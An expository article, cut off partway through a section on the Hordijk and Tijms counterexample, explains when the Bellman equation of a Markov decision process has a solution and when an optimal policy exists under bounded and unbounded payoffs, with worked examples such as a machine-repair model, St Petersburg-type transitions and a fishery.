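# When the Bellman equation has a solution and an optimal policy exists under unbounded payoffs

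## What is the Bellman equation, and why does it always have a solution when payoffs are bounded?

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of repeated choice under uncertainty. At each date a decision maker observes the state of a system, picks an action and collects a payoff. The system then moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Operations researchers use the model for inventories and for prices that change over time, and economists use it for saving and investment. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, characterises the best total payoff that the decision maker can reach from each state. It reduces a plan over infinitely many dates to what the online textbook at QuantEcon describes as a two-period problem involving the present and the future.

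The theory is oldest and simplest when there are finitely many states and actions. *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1962) credits Ronald Howard's 1960 book with solving that case. *Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Blackwell, 1965) then treated general state spaces, with payoffs that stay within fixed bounds. Under that restriction the equation has exactly one bounded solution, and the proof is short. Without it the equation may have no solution, as Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*. Going through the bounded proof step by step shows where it needs the bound.

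### The model and a two-state example

A Markov decision process has a set of states $s$ and, for each state, a set $A(s)$ of available actions. Choosing action $a$ in state $s$ yields an expected payoff $r(s,a)$, and the transition law $Q(\cdot|s,a)$ gives the probability distribution of the next state. With a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1, one unit received $n$ periods from now is worth $\delta^n$ units today. Throughout this section, payoffs are bounded, meaning that some number $M$ satisfies $|r(s,a)| \le M$ for every state and action.

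The same format also allows continuous states. In a savings problem from Light (2024), *A Course in Dynamic Optimization*, the state $s$ is wealth and the action $a$ is the amount saved, from 0 to $s$. The payoff is the utility $u(s-a)$ of consuming the rest, and next period's wealth is $Ra + y$, where $R$ is the return on savings and $y$ is random income.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for picking actions. It may look at the whole history of states and actions or only at the current state, in which case it is stationary. Starting from $s_0 = s$, a policy earns

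$$v_\pi(s) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The value function $v^*(s)$ is the supremum of $v_\pi(s)$ over all policies $\pi$, meaning the least number that no policy's value at $s$ exceeds. A policy is optimal if $v_\pi(s) = v^*(s)$ at every state. The definition does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists.

A machine is either good or worn, and $\delta = 1/2$. Running a good machine gently pays 6 and leaves it good. Running it hard pays 10 but leaves it worn with probability 1/2. Running a worn machine pays 3 and leaves it worn, while repairing it pays nothing and makes it good by the next period. There are four stationary policies, and the value of each solves two linear equations.

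| Good machine | Worn machine | Value from good | Value from worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| run gently | keep running | 12 | 6 |
| run gently | repair | 12 | 6 |
| run hard | keep running | 15.33 | 6 |
| run hard | repair | 16 | 8 |

Of the policies in the table, running hard and repairing is best from both states. But the table leaves out the infinitely many policies that depend on history, such as running hard only after two gentle periods, and these can't all be checked one by one.

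The Bellman equation replaces that search. Define the Bellman operator $T$, which turns a function $v$ of the state into another function of the state:

$$(Tv)(s) = \sup_{a \in A(s)} \left\{ r(s,a) + \delta \int v \, dQ(\cdot|s,a) \right\}.$$

If $v(s')$ is the value the decision maker expects from arriving in state $s'$ tomorrow, then $(Tv)(s)$ is the highest value they can get from state $s$ by choosing today's action. The Bellman equation is $v = Tv$, where the function $v$ is the unknown. In the machine example, $v(\text{good}) = 16$ and $v(\text{worn}) = 8$ solve it. From a good machine, running hard gives $10 + \tfrac12(\tfrac12 \cdot 16 + \tfrac12 \cdot 8) = 16$, while running gently gives $6 + \tfrac12 \cdot 16 = 14$. From a worn machine, repairing it gives $0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 16 = 8$, while continuing to run it gives $3 + \tfrac12 \cdot 8 = 7$.

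### Why there is exactly one bounded solution

The distance between two bounded functions is the largest gap between them, $\|f-g\| = \sup_s |f(s)-g(s)|$, called the sup norm. The proof shows that $T$ shrinks this distance by the factor $\delta$, and that a map that shrinks distances in this way has exactly one fixed point.

Blackwell proves the first half using two properties of $T$. First, $T$ is monotone, meaning that if $f \ge g$ at every state, then $Tf \ge Tg$. This holds because $f$ has at least as large an expectation as $g$ under every action, and taking the supremum preserves the order. Second, $T$ discounts constants. Adding a constant $c$ to $f$ adds $\delta c$ to the quantity inside the braces for every action, so $T(f+c) = Tf + \delta c$.

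Now let $f$ and $g$ be bounded. By the definition of the distance, $f \le g + \|f-g\|$ at every state. Apply $T$ to both sides. Monotonicity keeps the inequality, and discounting pulls out the constant:

$$Tf \le T(g + \|f-g\|) = Tg + \delta\|f-g\|.$$

Swapping $f$ and $g$ gives the reverse inequality, and the two inequalities together yield $\|Tf - Tg\| \le \delta\|f-g\|$. So $T$ is a contraction of modulus $\delta$. It also maps bounded functions to bounded functions, since $|Tf| \le M + \delta\|f\|$.

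The second half is Banach's fixed-point theorem, which Light's lecture notes prove in a few lines. There cannot be two bounded solutions $v$ and $v'$, because then $\|v - v'\| = \|Tv - Tv'\| \le \delta\|v-v'\|$, which forces the distance to be zero. To find one, start from any bounded function $v_0$ and apply $T$ over and over, so that $v_{n+1} = Tv_n$. Each step is at most $\delta$ times as long as the step before, hence $\|v_{n+1}-v_n\| \le \delta^n\|v_1-v_0\|$. Adding up all the steps after the $m$-th gives, for every $n \ge m$,

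$$\|v_n - v_m\| \le \frac{\delta^m}{1-\delta}\|v_1-v_0\|.$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $m$ grows, so the functions $v_n$ get uniformly close to one another across states. Because the space of bounded functions is complete, the sequence converges to a bounded function $v$. Since $\|Tv - v_{n+1}\| \le \delta\|v - v_n\|$, the sequence also converges to $Tv$, so $Tv = v$.

The size of the solution follows at once. From $v = Tv$ comes $\|v\| \le M + \delta\|v\|$, that is,

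$$|v(s)| \le \frac{M}{1-\delta} \quad \text{for every } s.$$

A decision maker who collects $M$ in every period forever earns exactly this bound, so no smaller bound would hold for all models. For the machine, $M = 10$ and the bound is 20, while the true maximum is 16.

The construction doubles as an algorithm, value iteration. Starting the machine example from $v_0 = 0$ produces these numbers:

| Applications of $T$ | Good | Worn | Largest error |
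|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 13.25 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 14.56 | 6.63 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 15.30 | 7.28 | 0.72 |

The error at least halves with each application, as it must when the modulus is $1/2$. The row for $n$ applications also gives the best payoff in a problem that stops after $n$ periods. The best action can change with the horizon. For example, with one period left it is better to keep running a worn machine (a payoff of 3, against 0 for repair), but with two left it is better to repair it (5 against 4.5).

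On a finite or countable state space, every bounded function is an admissible candidate for $v$, but on a continuum the integral in $T$ is defined only for measurable functions. The argument then requires a class of candidates that is closed under uniform limits and that $T$ maps into itself. Even when payoffs and transitions are Borel measurable, the value function may not be, as an example in Blackwell's 1965 paper shows. Light (2026), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, states the requirement as an explicit assumption on $T$ and then uses essentially the same proof as for finitely many states. The continuity conditions discussed later provide a suitable class for most applied models.

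### Why the solution is the value, and a greedy policy is optimal

So far we know only that $v$ solves the Bellman equation. We need a separate proof that it equals $v^*$, the best that any policy can achieve. The proof expands the equation period by period and checks that the remaining term goes to zero as the number of periods grows.

Take any policy, history-dependent or not. Since $v(s_0)$ is a supremum over actions, it is at least what the policy's own first action delivers: $v(s_0) \ge r(s_0,a_0) + \delta E[v(s_1)]$. The same inequality holds at $s_1$, then at $s_2$, and so on. Substituting $n$ times gives

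$$v(s) \ge E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\delta^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] + \delta^n E_\pi[v(s_n)].$$

The final term is the tail, the value the decision maker still expects to collect after date $n$. Its size is at most $\delta^n M/(1-\delta)$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, while the sum converges to $v_\pi(s)$. Therefore $v(s) \ge v_\pi(s)$ for every policy, so $v \ge v^*$.

For the other direction, suppose that some action attains the supremum in the Bellman equation at every state. A policy that always picks such an action is greedy. Under a greedy policy each inequality above is an equality, so for every $n$

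$$v(s) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\delta^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] + \delta^n E[v(s_n)].$$

As $n$ goes to infinity, the tail vanishes again, so $v(s)$ equals what the greedy policy earns. No policy earns more than $v^*$, so $v \le v^*$. Hence $v = v^*$, and the greedy policy, which depends only on the current state, is optimal. The table of four policies left open whether a policy that uses history could beat running hard and repairing, and this proof shows that none can.

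If the machine starts out good and we follow the greedy policy for three periods, the expected discounted payoffs are 10, 2.5 and 1.875, which add up to 14.375. After three moves the machine is good with probability 0.625 and worn with probability 0.375, so $E[v(s_3)] = 13$ and the tail is $13/8 = 1.625$. The payoffs and the tail sum to exactly 16. By the tenth period the tail is below 0.016.

The solution of the Bellman equation equals the value even if no action attains the supremum. To see this, we can fix a small $\varepsilon > 0$ and pick, at each state, an action that comes within $\varepsilon(1-\delta)$ of the supremum. This policy loses at most $\varepsilon(1-\delta)$ per period, so its total discounted loss is at most $\varepsilon$ and it earns at least $v - \varepsilon$. Light's 2026 note separates two conclusions that textbooks for finite models tend to merge. The first is that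 for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a stationary policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, provided that the near-best actions can be chosen measurably. The second is that an exactly optimal policy exists only if the maximum is attained.

### When some action attains the maximum

Even when payoffs are bounded and the Bellman equation has a solution, an optimal policy may not exist, because there may be no action that attains the supremum in the equation. Consider a model with a single state, actions $a = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ and payoff $1 - 1/a$. The Bellman equation is $v = \sup_a(1-1/a) + \delta v = 1 + \delta v$, with the solution $v = 1/(1-\delta)$. Every action gives a payoff below 1, so no policy of any kind attains this value. Repeating action $a$ forever falls short by $1/(a(1-\delta))$, which is 0.02 for $\delta = 1/2$ and $a = 100$. Choosing ever larger actions over time also falls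 short, because the first period loses $1/a_0$ and no later period can make up for it.

The action set in the example is not compact. A set is compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member of the set, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no such subsequence. Adding an action "infinity", to which the others converge, makes the set compact. If the new action pays 1, a maximum exists. If it pays 0, there is still no maximum, because the payoff drops at the limit. So compactness guarantees a maximum only when combined with some continuity of the payoff.

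The usual conditions are these.

- The set $A(s)$ is non-empty and compact at every state, and it does not suddenly lose actions at a limit: if $s_k \to s$ and $a_k \in A(s_k)$, then some subsequence of the $a_k$ converges to an action in $A(s)$.
- The payoff $r$ is continuous in $(s,a)$. Upper semicontinuity is enough, meaning that the payoff at a limit point is never below the limit of payoffs nearby, though it may jump above it.
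- The transition law is weakly continuous: if states and actions converge, the expectation of every bounded continuous function of the next state converges too.

The requirement on action sets holds when a person can save any amount between 0 and current wealth. It fails when the action set is $[0,1]$ for $s < 1$ but only $\{0\}$ at $s = 1$. If the payoff is $a$, the best payoff in that case is 1 at every state below 1 and 0 at $s = 1$.

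The proof that these conditions suffice relies on the fact that, when payoffs are bounded, $T$ maps bounded upper semicontinuous functions to bounded upper semicontinuous functions. Suppose that $v$ is bounded and upper semicontinuous. Then $v$ is the limit of a decreasing sequence of bounded continuous functions. By weak continuity, the expectation of each of these functions is continuous in $(s,a)$, and a decreasing limit of continuous functions is upper semicontinuous. So $h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \delta\int v\,dQ(\cdot|s,a)$ is upper semicontinuous. Choose actions $a_k$ such that $h(s,a_k)$ approaches $\sup_a h(s,a)$. By compactness, a subsequence converges to some $a^* \in A(s)$, and upper semicontinuity gives $h(s,a^*) \ge \sup_a h(s,a)$, so $a^*$ attains the supremum. The same argument along a converging sequence of states shows that $Tv$ is upper semicontinuous.

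Hence $T$ maps the bounded upper semicontinuous functions into themselves. This class is closed under uniform limits, so Banach's theorem applies within it, and $v^*$ belongs to it. By a measurable selection theorem, there is a measurable function that assigns a maximising action to each state, and this function is an optimal stationary policy. Light's lecture notes trace this version to work by Ashok Maitra in 1968.

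Bäuerle, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2020), in *Stochastic dynamic programming with non-linear discounting*, list two sets of assumptions that authors use interchangeably. One is the set above, including weak continuity, with a few additions for unbounded payoffs. The other does not require continuity in the state, but it requires that, at each state, the probability of every Borel set of next states vary continuously with $a$. This is hard to satisfy when there is little noise. For example, if the next state equals the action, and actions $a_k \neq a$ converge to $a$, the probability of landing exactly on $a$ is 0 for every $a_k$ but 1 for $a$. The second condition therefore fails, although the transition is weakly continuous. A savings problem without random income thus needs the weak version, whereas a model with discontinuous jumps in the state but plenty of noise may need the second set.

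### Where the bound on payoffs did its work

The argument used the assumption $|r| \le M$ in four places. Harrison (1972), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, did without it, requiring only a bound on the expected change in payoff from one period to the next.

1. Expectations are finite. Under every policy the discounted payoffs add up to at most $M/(1-\delta)$ in absolute value, so $v_\pi$ exists, $v^*$ is a finite number at each state, and the integral inside $T$ never takes the form $\infty - \infty$.

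2. $T$ is a contraction. Monotonicity and discounting are algebra, and they survive for large functions as long as the integrals exist. The distance does not. If $\|f-g\|$ is infinite, the inequality $\|Tf-Tg\| \le \delta\|f-g\|$ is true and useless. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) has the standard case: logarithmic utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the value function then has infinite sup norm. The common remedy is to divide by a weight function before measuring distances.

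3. The tail vanishes. The proof that the solution equals the value, and that a greedy policy is optimal, needed $\delta^n E[v(s_n)] \to 0$. A bounded $v$ makes this automatic, because $\delta^n$ shrinks and $E[v(s_n)]$ cannot grow. If $v$ is unbounded, the expected value may grow as fast as discounting shrinks it, and the leftover term need not disappear.

4. Weak continuity carries over to the value function. The definition covers bounded continuous functions of the next state and no others. Since $v^*$ is bounded, its expectation inherits enough continuity from the transition law for a best action to exist. For an unbounded $v^*$, a vanishing probability of reaching an ever more valuable state can make the expectation drop at the limit, and the best action can disappear with it.

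## How can unbounded payoffs leave the Bellman equation without a solution?

When payoffs are unbounded, the value function can be infinite and the integral in the Bellman operator may not exist. "The Bellman equation has no solution" can then mean three things.

- No real-valued function solves the equation. Whatever finite numbers one assigns to the states, the two sides differ somewhere.
- No function in a chosen class solves it, though a function outside the class may. The class might be the bounded functions, or the non-negative ones.
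- The right-hand side is undefined, because the expectation in it sets an infinite gain against an infinite loss.

The Bellman equation can have no solution in one class of functions but have one in a larger class. Suppose that the state $s > 0$ never changes, the payoff in each period is $s$, and $\delta = 0.9$. Then no bounded function solves the equation, but $v(s) = 10s$ does, and it is the true value. In the next two examples, no real-valued function solves the equation.

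### An infinite expectation after one step

From state 0 the system moves to state $2^k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, for $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ State $2^k$ pays $2^k$ and sends the system back to 0, which pays nothing. There is only one action, so the Bellman equation reads

$$v(0) = \delta\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k}v(2^k), \qquad v(2^k) = 2^k + \delta v(0).$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

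$$v(0) = \delta(1 + 1 + 1 + \cdots) + \delta^2 v(0),$$

which no real number satisfies. The sum is the one in the St Petersburg gamble, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a lottery whose prizes are all finite and whose expected prize is infinite. Discounting does not help, since it only multiplies an infinite expectation by $\delta$. Oddly, the discounted prizes along a single path add up to a finite total with probability 1; it is the average over paths that diverges.

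The failure is easy to miss on a computer. Suppose that prizes above $2^K$ pay nothing. The value from state 0 is then $\delta K/(1-\delta^2)$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $K = 30$, the value is only 20, although the largest prize exceeds a billion. Each doubling of the largest prize adds only two thirds to the value, so the computed value can look moderate even though it grows without limit as $K$ increases.

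The Bellman equation can have a solution even when prizes are unbounded. If state $2^k$ has probability $3\cdot 4^{-k}$ instead, the prizes are the same but the expected prize is 3, and with $\delta = 0.5$ the equation gives $v(0) = 2$.

### Waiting for ever larger payoffs

The value can be infinite even when nothing is random. In state $i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ the decision maker either stops and collects a final payoff of $i\delta^{-i}$, or receives nothing and moves to state $i+1$.

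With $\delta = 0.5$, the payoffs for stopping in the first four states are 2, 8, 24 and 64. Reaching state $n$ from state 1 takes $n-1$ periods, so stopping there is worth $\delta^{n-1}\cdot n\delta^{-n} = n/\delta = 2n$ today. Never stopping is worth 0. Each of these plans has a finite value, but the values have no upper bound.

The Bellman equation is $v(i) = \max\{i\delta^{-i},\ \delta v(i+1)\}$. Any solution satisfies $v(i) \ge \delta v(i+1)$, and using this $k$ times gives

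$$v(i) \ge \delta^k v(i+k) \ge \delta^k (i+k)\delta^{-(i+k)} = (i+k)\delta^{-i}.$$

This holds for every $k$, so $v(i)$ cannot be a real number. Every iterate of value iteration from zero is finite, but the values at state 1 are 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, which have no finite limit.

A decision maker who may randomise can reach an infinite value with a single policy. For example, stopping in state $n$ with probability $6/(\pi^2n^2)$ has an expected payoff proportional to $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots$, which diverges. Yu (2014) states in *On Convergence of Value Iteration for a Class of Total Cost* that, if payoffs are non-negative and policies may randomise, every policy has a finite value exactly when the supremum is finite. If the supremum is infinite, then for each $m$ some policy is worth at least $2^m$. Choosing that policy with probability $2^{-m}$ is a St Petersburg gamble, which has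 infinite expected value even if each of the policies has a finite value.

The Bellman equation in this example narrowly fails to have a solution, because the stopping payoff grows from one state to the next by the factor $(1+1/i)/\delta$, which is barely above $1/\delta$ when $i$ is large. If the payoff were $\delta^{-i}$, every stopping date would have the same value and $v(i) = \delta^{-i}$ would solve the equation. With slightly smaller payoffs, the value can be finite even though no policy attains it.

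### A finite solution when the value is infinite

Now let the state be any $s > 0$, with a single action that pays $s$ and moves the state to $1.2s$, and let $\delta = 0.9$. The payoff after $t$ periods is worth $1.08^t s$ today, so the discounted sum diverges and $v^*(s) = \infty$. The Bellman equation, $v(s) = s + 0.9\,v(1.2s)$, still has the real-valued solution $v(s) = -12.5s$, because $s - 13.5s = -12.5s$.

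The solution comes from trying $v(s) = cs$, which requires $c = 1 + 1.08c$. The same algebra gives the right answer whenever payoffs grow more slowly than discounting shrinks them:

| Growth factor of the state | Growth factor times $\delta$ | True value | Linear solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.900 | $10s$ | $10s$ |
| 1.05 | 0.945 | $18.2s$ | $18.2s$ |
| 1.10 | 0.990 | $100s$ | $100s$ |
| 1.20 | 1.080 | infinite | $-12.5s$ |

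The linear solution is the formula for the sum of a geometric series, which still gives a number when the series diverges. Expanding the equation over ten periods from $s = 1$ gives payoffs of about 14.5 and a tail $\delta^{10}v(s_{10})$ of about $-27$, which add up to the negative value $-12.5$. In the bounded case the tail shrank to zero, but here it grows in absolute value as fast as the payoffs and cancels them.

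So whether this equation has a solution depends on which functions are allowed as candidates. It has a linear solution but no non-negative one, and the value function must be non-negative because payoffs are never negative. Anderson and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that payoffs grow at most linearly with the size of the state, and that the growth factor in their bound on the expected size of the next state is below $1/\delta$, which would be 1.11 here.

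### Infinite gains against infinite losses

A small change to the St Petersburg example makes the equation meaningless at state 0. Suppose the system moves from 0 to $2^k$ or $-2^k$, each with probability $2^{-k-1}$, for $k = 1, 2, \ldots$, and each other state $s$ pays $s$ before returning to 0. For any real $v(0)$, the gains contribute $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + \cdots$ to the expectation and the losses contribute $-\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 - \cdots$. The expectation does not exist because the sum depends on the order of its terms. The prizes cancel if each gain is paired with a loss, but the sum is infinite if two gains are taken for every loss.

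*Generalized Models of Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Neustroev, 2022) explains that this cannot happen with finitely many states, because a weighted sum of finitely many finite values does not depend on the order of its terms. With countably many states, the sum may depend on the order, even if every value is finite.

Gains and losses can also fail to cancel over time. In one of Neustroev's examples, the payoff at date $t$ is $(-1/\delta)^t$. The discounted payoffs form the series $1 - 1 + 1 - 1 + \cdots$, which does not converge, so the only policy has no value. If the state records the date, the Bellman equation is $v(t) = (-1/\delta)^t + \delta v(t+1)$. All of its terms are finite, and $v(t) = \tfrac12(-1/\delta)^t$ solves it. This solution gives date 0 the value $\tfrac12$, even though the policy has no value there.

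Yu uses a condition called general convergence, which rules out $\infty - \infty$. Yu's paper minimises costs, but restated for payoffs, the condition requires the positive payoffs to have a finite expected total under every policy. The expected total payoff is then either finite or $-\infty$, and individual payoffs can be arbitrarily negative. The condition excludes every infinite-value example above. Checking it for every policy is infeasible in most models, so people verify a drift condition that implies it.

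### Every non-negative solution lies above the value

Suppose that $r \ge 0$ and that some $v \ge 0$, possibly infinite at some states, satisfies $v = Tv$. Then $v \ge v^*$, so $v$ can be finite only at states where $v^*$ is finite.

For any policy $\pi$, expanding the equation $n$ times as in the bounded case gives

$$v(s) \ge E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\delta^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] + \delta^n E_\pi[v(s_n)].$$

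There is no reason now for the tail to vanish, but it is non-negative, so dropping it leaves a valid inequality:

$$v(s) \ge E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\delta^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{for every } n.$$

The sums increase with $n$, so the right-hand side converges to $v_\pi(s)$ by the monotone convergence theorem, which lets limits pass through expectations of increasing non-negative quantities. So $v(s) \ge v_\pi(s)$ for every policy, and taking the supremum over policies gives $v \ge v^*$.

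If $v^*$ is infinite at even one state, every non-negative solution is infinite there, so none is real-valued. The theorem does not cover the solution $-12.5s$ because its tail is negative, and dropping a negative tail would reverse the inequality.

### What infinite values recover

Given the theorem, one option is to accept $\infty$ as a value. Blackwell did this for non-negative payoffs in 1967 and called the theory positive dynamic programming. Strauch had treated non-positive payoffs a year earlier. Both theories are usually stated without discounting, but they also cover discounted problems, because discounting can be replaced by a probability $1-\delta$ that the process ends each period.

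With non-negative payoffs the equation always has a solution. Let $v_n$ be the result of applying $T$ to the zero function $n$ times, that is, the best payoff over $n$ periods. The functions $v_n$ increase with $n$, so they have a limit $v_\infty$, which may be infinite. Monotone convergence and a change in the order of two suprema give

$$Tv_\infty = \sup_a \sup_n \left\{r + \delta\int v_n\,dQ\right\} = \sup_n \sup_a \left\{r + \delta\int v_n\,dQ\right\} = \sup_n v_{n+1} = v_\infty.$$

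So $v_\infty$ solves the equation, and by the theorem $v_\infty \ge v^*$. Periods after the $n$th can only add to a plan's payoff, so $v_n \le v^*$ for every $n$, and therefore $v_\infty = v^*$. The value function is the smallest non-negative solution. This proof is complete for countable state spaces, but with a continuum of states the measurability problem of the bounded case arises again.

In the St Petersburg, waiting and growth examples, this solution is $\infty$ at every state. The restriction to non-negative functions matters because the constant $-\infty$ also satisfies the St Petersburg equation.

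Suppose payoffs are non-negative and $v^*$ is finite. Frid (1970), in *On a problem of D. Blackwell from the theory of dynamic programming*, showed that for any probability distribution over starting states and any fraction $\lambda < 1$, some stationary policy earns at least $\lambda v^*$ from almost every starting state. This allows a shortfall of $(1-\lambda)v^*$, which is uniformly small only if $v^*$ is bounded. Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming*, a critique of Blackwell's article, describes an example of Blackwell's in which no stationary policy comes within a fixed $\varepsilon$ of the optimum from almost every starting state. *A Note on Positive Dynamic Programming* shows that, for countable state spaces, value iteration from zero still converges when some payoffs are negative, as long as the value function is non-negative.

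An infinite value, however, gives little guidance on which policy to choose. Neustroev gives a problem with one state and two actions, which at date $t$ pay $\delta^{-t}$ and $2\delta^{-t}$. Every policy has infinite value and so counts as optimal, although always choosing the second action earns twice as much as always choosing the first over any finite number of periods.

For payoffs that are never positive, Strauch (1966), in *Negative dynamic programming*, let values range over $[-\infty, 0]$. The value function again solves the Bellman equation, this time as the largest solution in that range. To see why it is the largest, let $w \le 0$ be any solution, and follow a policy that comes within $\varepsilon(1-\delta)$ of the supremum at each state. Then

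$$w(s) \le E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\delta^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] + \delta^n E[w(s_n)] + \varepsilon.$$

Here the tail is at most zero, so we can drop it and the inequality still holds. Letting $n \to \infty$ then gives $w \le v^* + \varepsilon$. If the maximum is attained at every state, the same steps with $w = v^*$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ show that a greedy policy is optimal.

Value iteration from zero is less reliable in the negative case. Suppose the decision maker picks a whole number $n \ge 1$ and pays a bill of $\delta^{-n}$ after $n$ periods. Every choice costs 1 in present value, so the value at the start is $-1$. But in a problem with $m$ periods, picking $n = m$ pushes the bill past the end, so every iterate is 0 at the start, and so is the limit. Applying $T$ to the limit gives the correct $-1$, because the limit already includes the full bill at every state after the choice.

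One extra application of $T$ is not always enough. Maitra and Sudderth (1990), in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming*, proved that alternating between applying $T$ and taking limits always reaches the value function if continued transfinitely, meaning past any ordinary infinite sequence. They also present an example of Blackwell's in which no countable number of steps is enough. Yu notes that ordinary value iteration does converge if each state has only finitely many actions, or under suitable compactness conditions.

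## If the equation has a solution, is that solution the true value?

A solution to the Bellman equation is not always the true value. The equation relates the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it, and a function can satisfy it at every state while counting payoffs that never arrive. With bounded payoffs, the only bounded solution is the value function. If unbounded functions are allowed, the equation can have infinitely many solutions. Even when the solution is the value function, the policy that is greedy for it may earn nothing.

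### Infinitely many solutions without any payoffs

Suppose the state is a whole number $x \ge 1$, and the only action has a payoff of 0 and moves the system to $x+1$. The true value is 0 in every state. The Bellman equation is $v(x) = \delta v(x+1)$, and $v(x) = c/\delta^x$ solves it for every real number $c$. Bäuerle and colleagues use this example to show that an upper bound on payoffs does not make the solution unique.

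With $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, states 1, 2 and 3 have values 2, 4 and 8, and so on. State 1 is worth 2 only because state 2 will be worth 4 one period later, and state 2 is worth 4 only because state 3 will be worth 8. After $n$ periods the decision maker has collected nothing, and the discounted tail $\delta^n \cdot c/\delta^{x+n} = c/\delta^x$ still equals the initial value. If $c$ is negative, the values reflect a loss that grows as fast as discounting shrinks it and never occurs.

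The same thing can happen when the system is almost certain to come to rest. *Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) gives an undiscounted example in which the state moves from $x$ to $x/\alpha$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise moves to 0 and stays there. All costs and rewards are zero, so the true value is 0, yet $c|x|$ solves the equation for every $c$. If $\alpha = 1/2$ and the state starts at 1, it reaches 0 after two moves on average. After ten moves it is at 1,024 with probability 1/1,024 and at 0 otherwise, so the expected value of $|x|$ is still 1. Typical paths don't reveal the problem, because the expectation comes from ever rarer and larger states.

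### False solutions that some policy really earns

A false solution can still be the value of some policy. Bertsekas (2017), in *Stable Optimal Control and Semicontractive Dynamic Programming*, studies a system that drifts away from 0 unless the decision maker pushes it back. The state $s$ and the action $a$ are real numbers, the payoff is $-a^2$, and the next state is $\gamma s + a$ with $\gamma > 1$. Pushing lowers the payoff and being far from 0 does not, so the best policy is to do nothing, and $v^* = 0$.

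Now try $v(s) = -ps^2$. The best action against this function is $a = -\delta p\gamma s/(1+\delta p)$, and substituting it into the Bellman equation gives

$$p = \frac{\delta\gamma^2 p}{1+\delta p}.$$

So either $p = 0$ or $p = \gamma^2 - 1/\delta$. The second root is positive when $\delta\gamma^2 > 1$, that is, when the square of an uncontrolled state grows faster than discounting shrinks it.

With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 2$, the second solution is $-2s^2$. Its greedy policy is $a = -s$, which holds the state where it is and gives a payoff of $-s^2$ each period, for a total of $-2s^2$. The solution is therefore the correct total payoff of a bad policy. Value iteration started from $-0.01s^2$ converges to the same solution, reaching $-1.67s^2$ after ten applications of $T$. The starting function acts as a penalty on the final state, and each extra period of doing nothing doubles the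 present value of that penalty, so over a long horizon even a tiny penalty makes pushing worthwhile.

Without discounting, Bertsekas notes, the second solution is the best cost that linear policies can achieve if they must also steer the system to 0. Jelito and Stettner (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Stopping with Unbounded Terminal Cost Function*, find the same pattern in problems where a decision maker chooses when to stop and judges each rule by the expected exponential of its total cost. Among the solutions between zero and the cost of stopping at once, the smallest gives the best cost over all stopping rules, and the largest gives the best cost over rules with a fixed latest date. If a rule has finite expected cost, its expected cost with a deadline converges to its cost without one, as the deadline recedes, exactly when the costs under the different deadlines are uniformly integrable.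 This means that the contribution of costs above a threshold to the expectation shrinks to zero uniformly across deadlines as the threshold rises.

The number of solutions can grow quickly with the number of state variables. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (You, Molu and Abraham, 2025) claims that linear systems with quadratic costs and $n$ state variables have at least $\binom{2n}{n}$ solutions, only one of which stabilises the system. The paper also shows reinforcement learning methods converging to unstable solutions. Its count is too high in some cases because the proof assumes that a certain matrix is invertible. For example, two separate one-dimensional problems with different dynamics have $2 \times 2 = 4$ quadratic solutions, whereas the formula gives 6. However, $n$ such problems still have $2^n$ quadratic solutions.

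The stabilising solution is the true value in their setting, where the costs penalise the state, but not in Bertsekas's example, where the cost does not penalise the state.

Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Singh (2021), in *Necessity of the Terminal Condition in the Infinite Horizon Dynamic Optimization Problems*, give an economic example. A fish stock $s$ grows by a fixed percentage each year, the owner chooses a catch $a$, and the discount factor exactly offsets the growth. Suppose the stock grows by 25 per cent, so that $\delta = 0.8$, and a catch of $a$ pays $(10 - a/2)a$. The payoff peaks at 50 when the catch is 10, and larger catches pay less because they lower the price and raise costs.

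A stock of 40 regrows exactly 10 fish a year. With 40 or more, the owner can catch 10 a year for ever, and the value is $50/0.2 = 250$. With fewer, it is best to catch each year's growth, which is worth $12.5s - 0.15625s^2$. This quadratic solves the Bellman equation at every stock level, but above 40 it is not the true value. Its greedy policy always catches the whole growth, even when this lowers the price so much that revenue falls. At $s = 60$ it gives 187.5 instead of 250, and at $s = 100$ it gives $-312.5$, although an owner who never fishes earns 0. The standard method for such problems, guessing a quadratic solution and solving for its coefficients, produces this formula rather than the true value.

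### Hordijk and Tijms: the right value and a worthless greedy policy

In the previous section, stopping in state $i$ paid $i\delta^{-i}$, so the decision maker could always gain by waiting and the value was infinite. *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk and Tijms, 1971) uses a payoff that grows slowly enough to keep the value finite. In state $i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ the decision maker either stops and collects $(1-1/i)\delta^{-i}$, or collects nothing and moves to state $i+1$. The paper states the problem in costs, the negatives of these payoffs.

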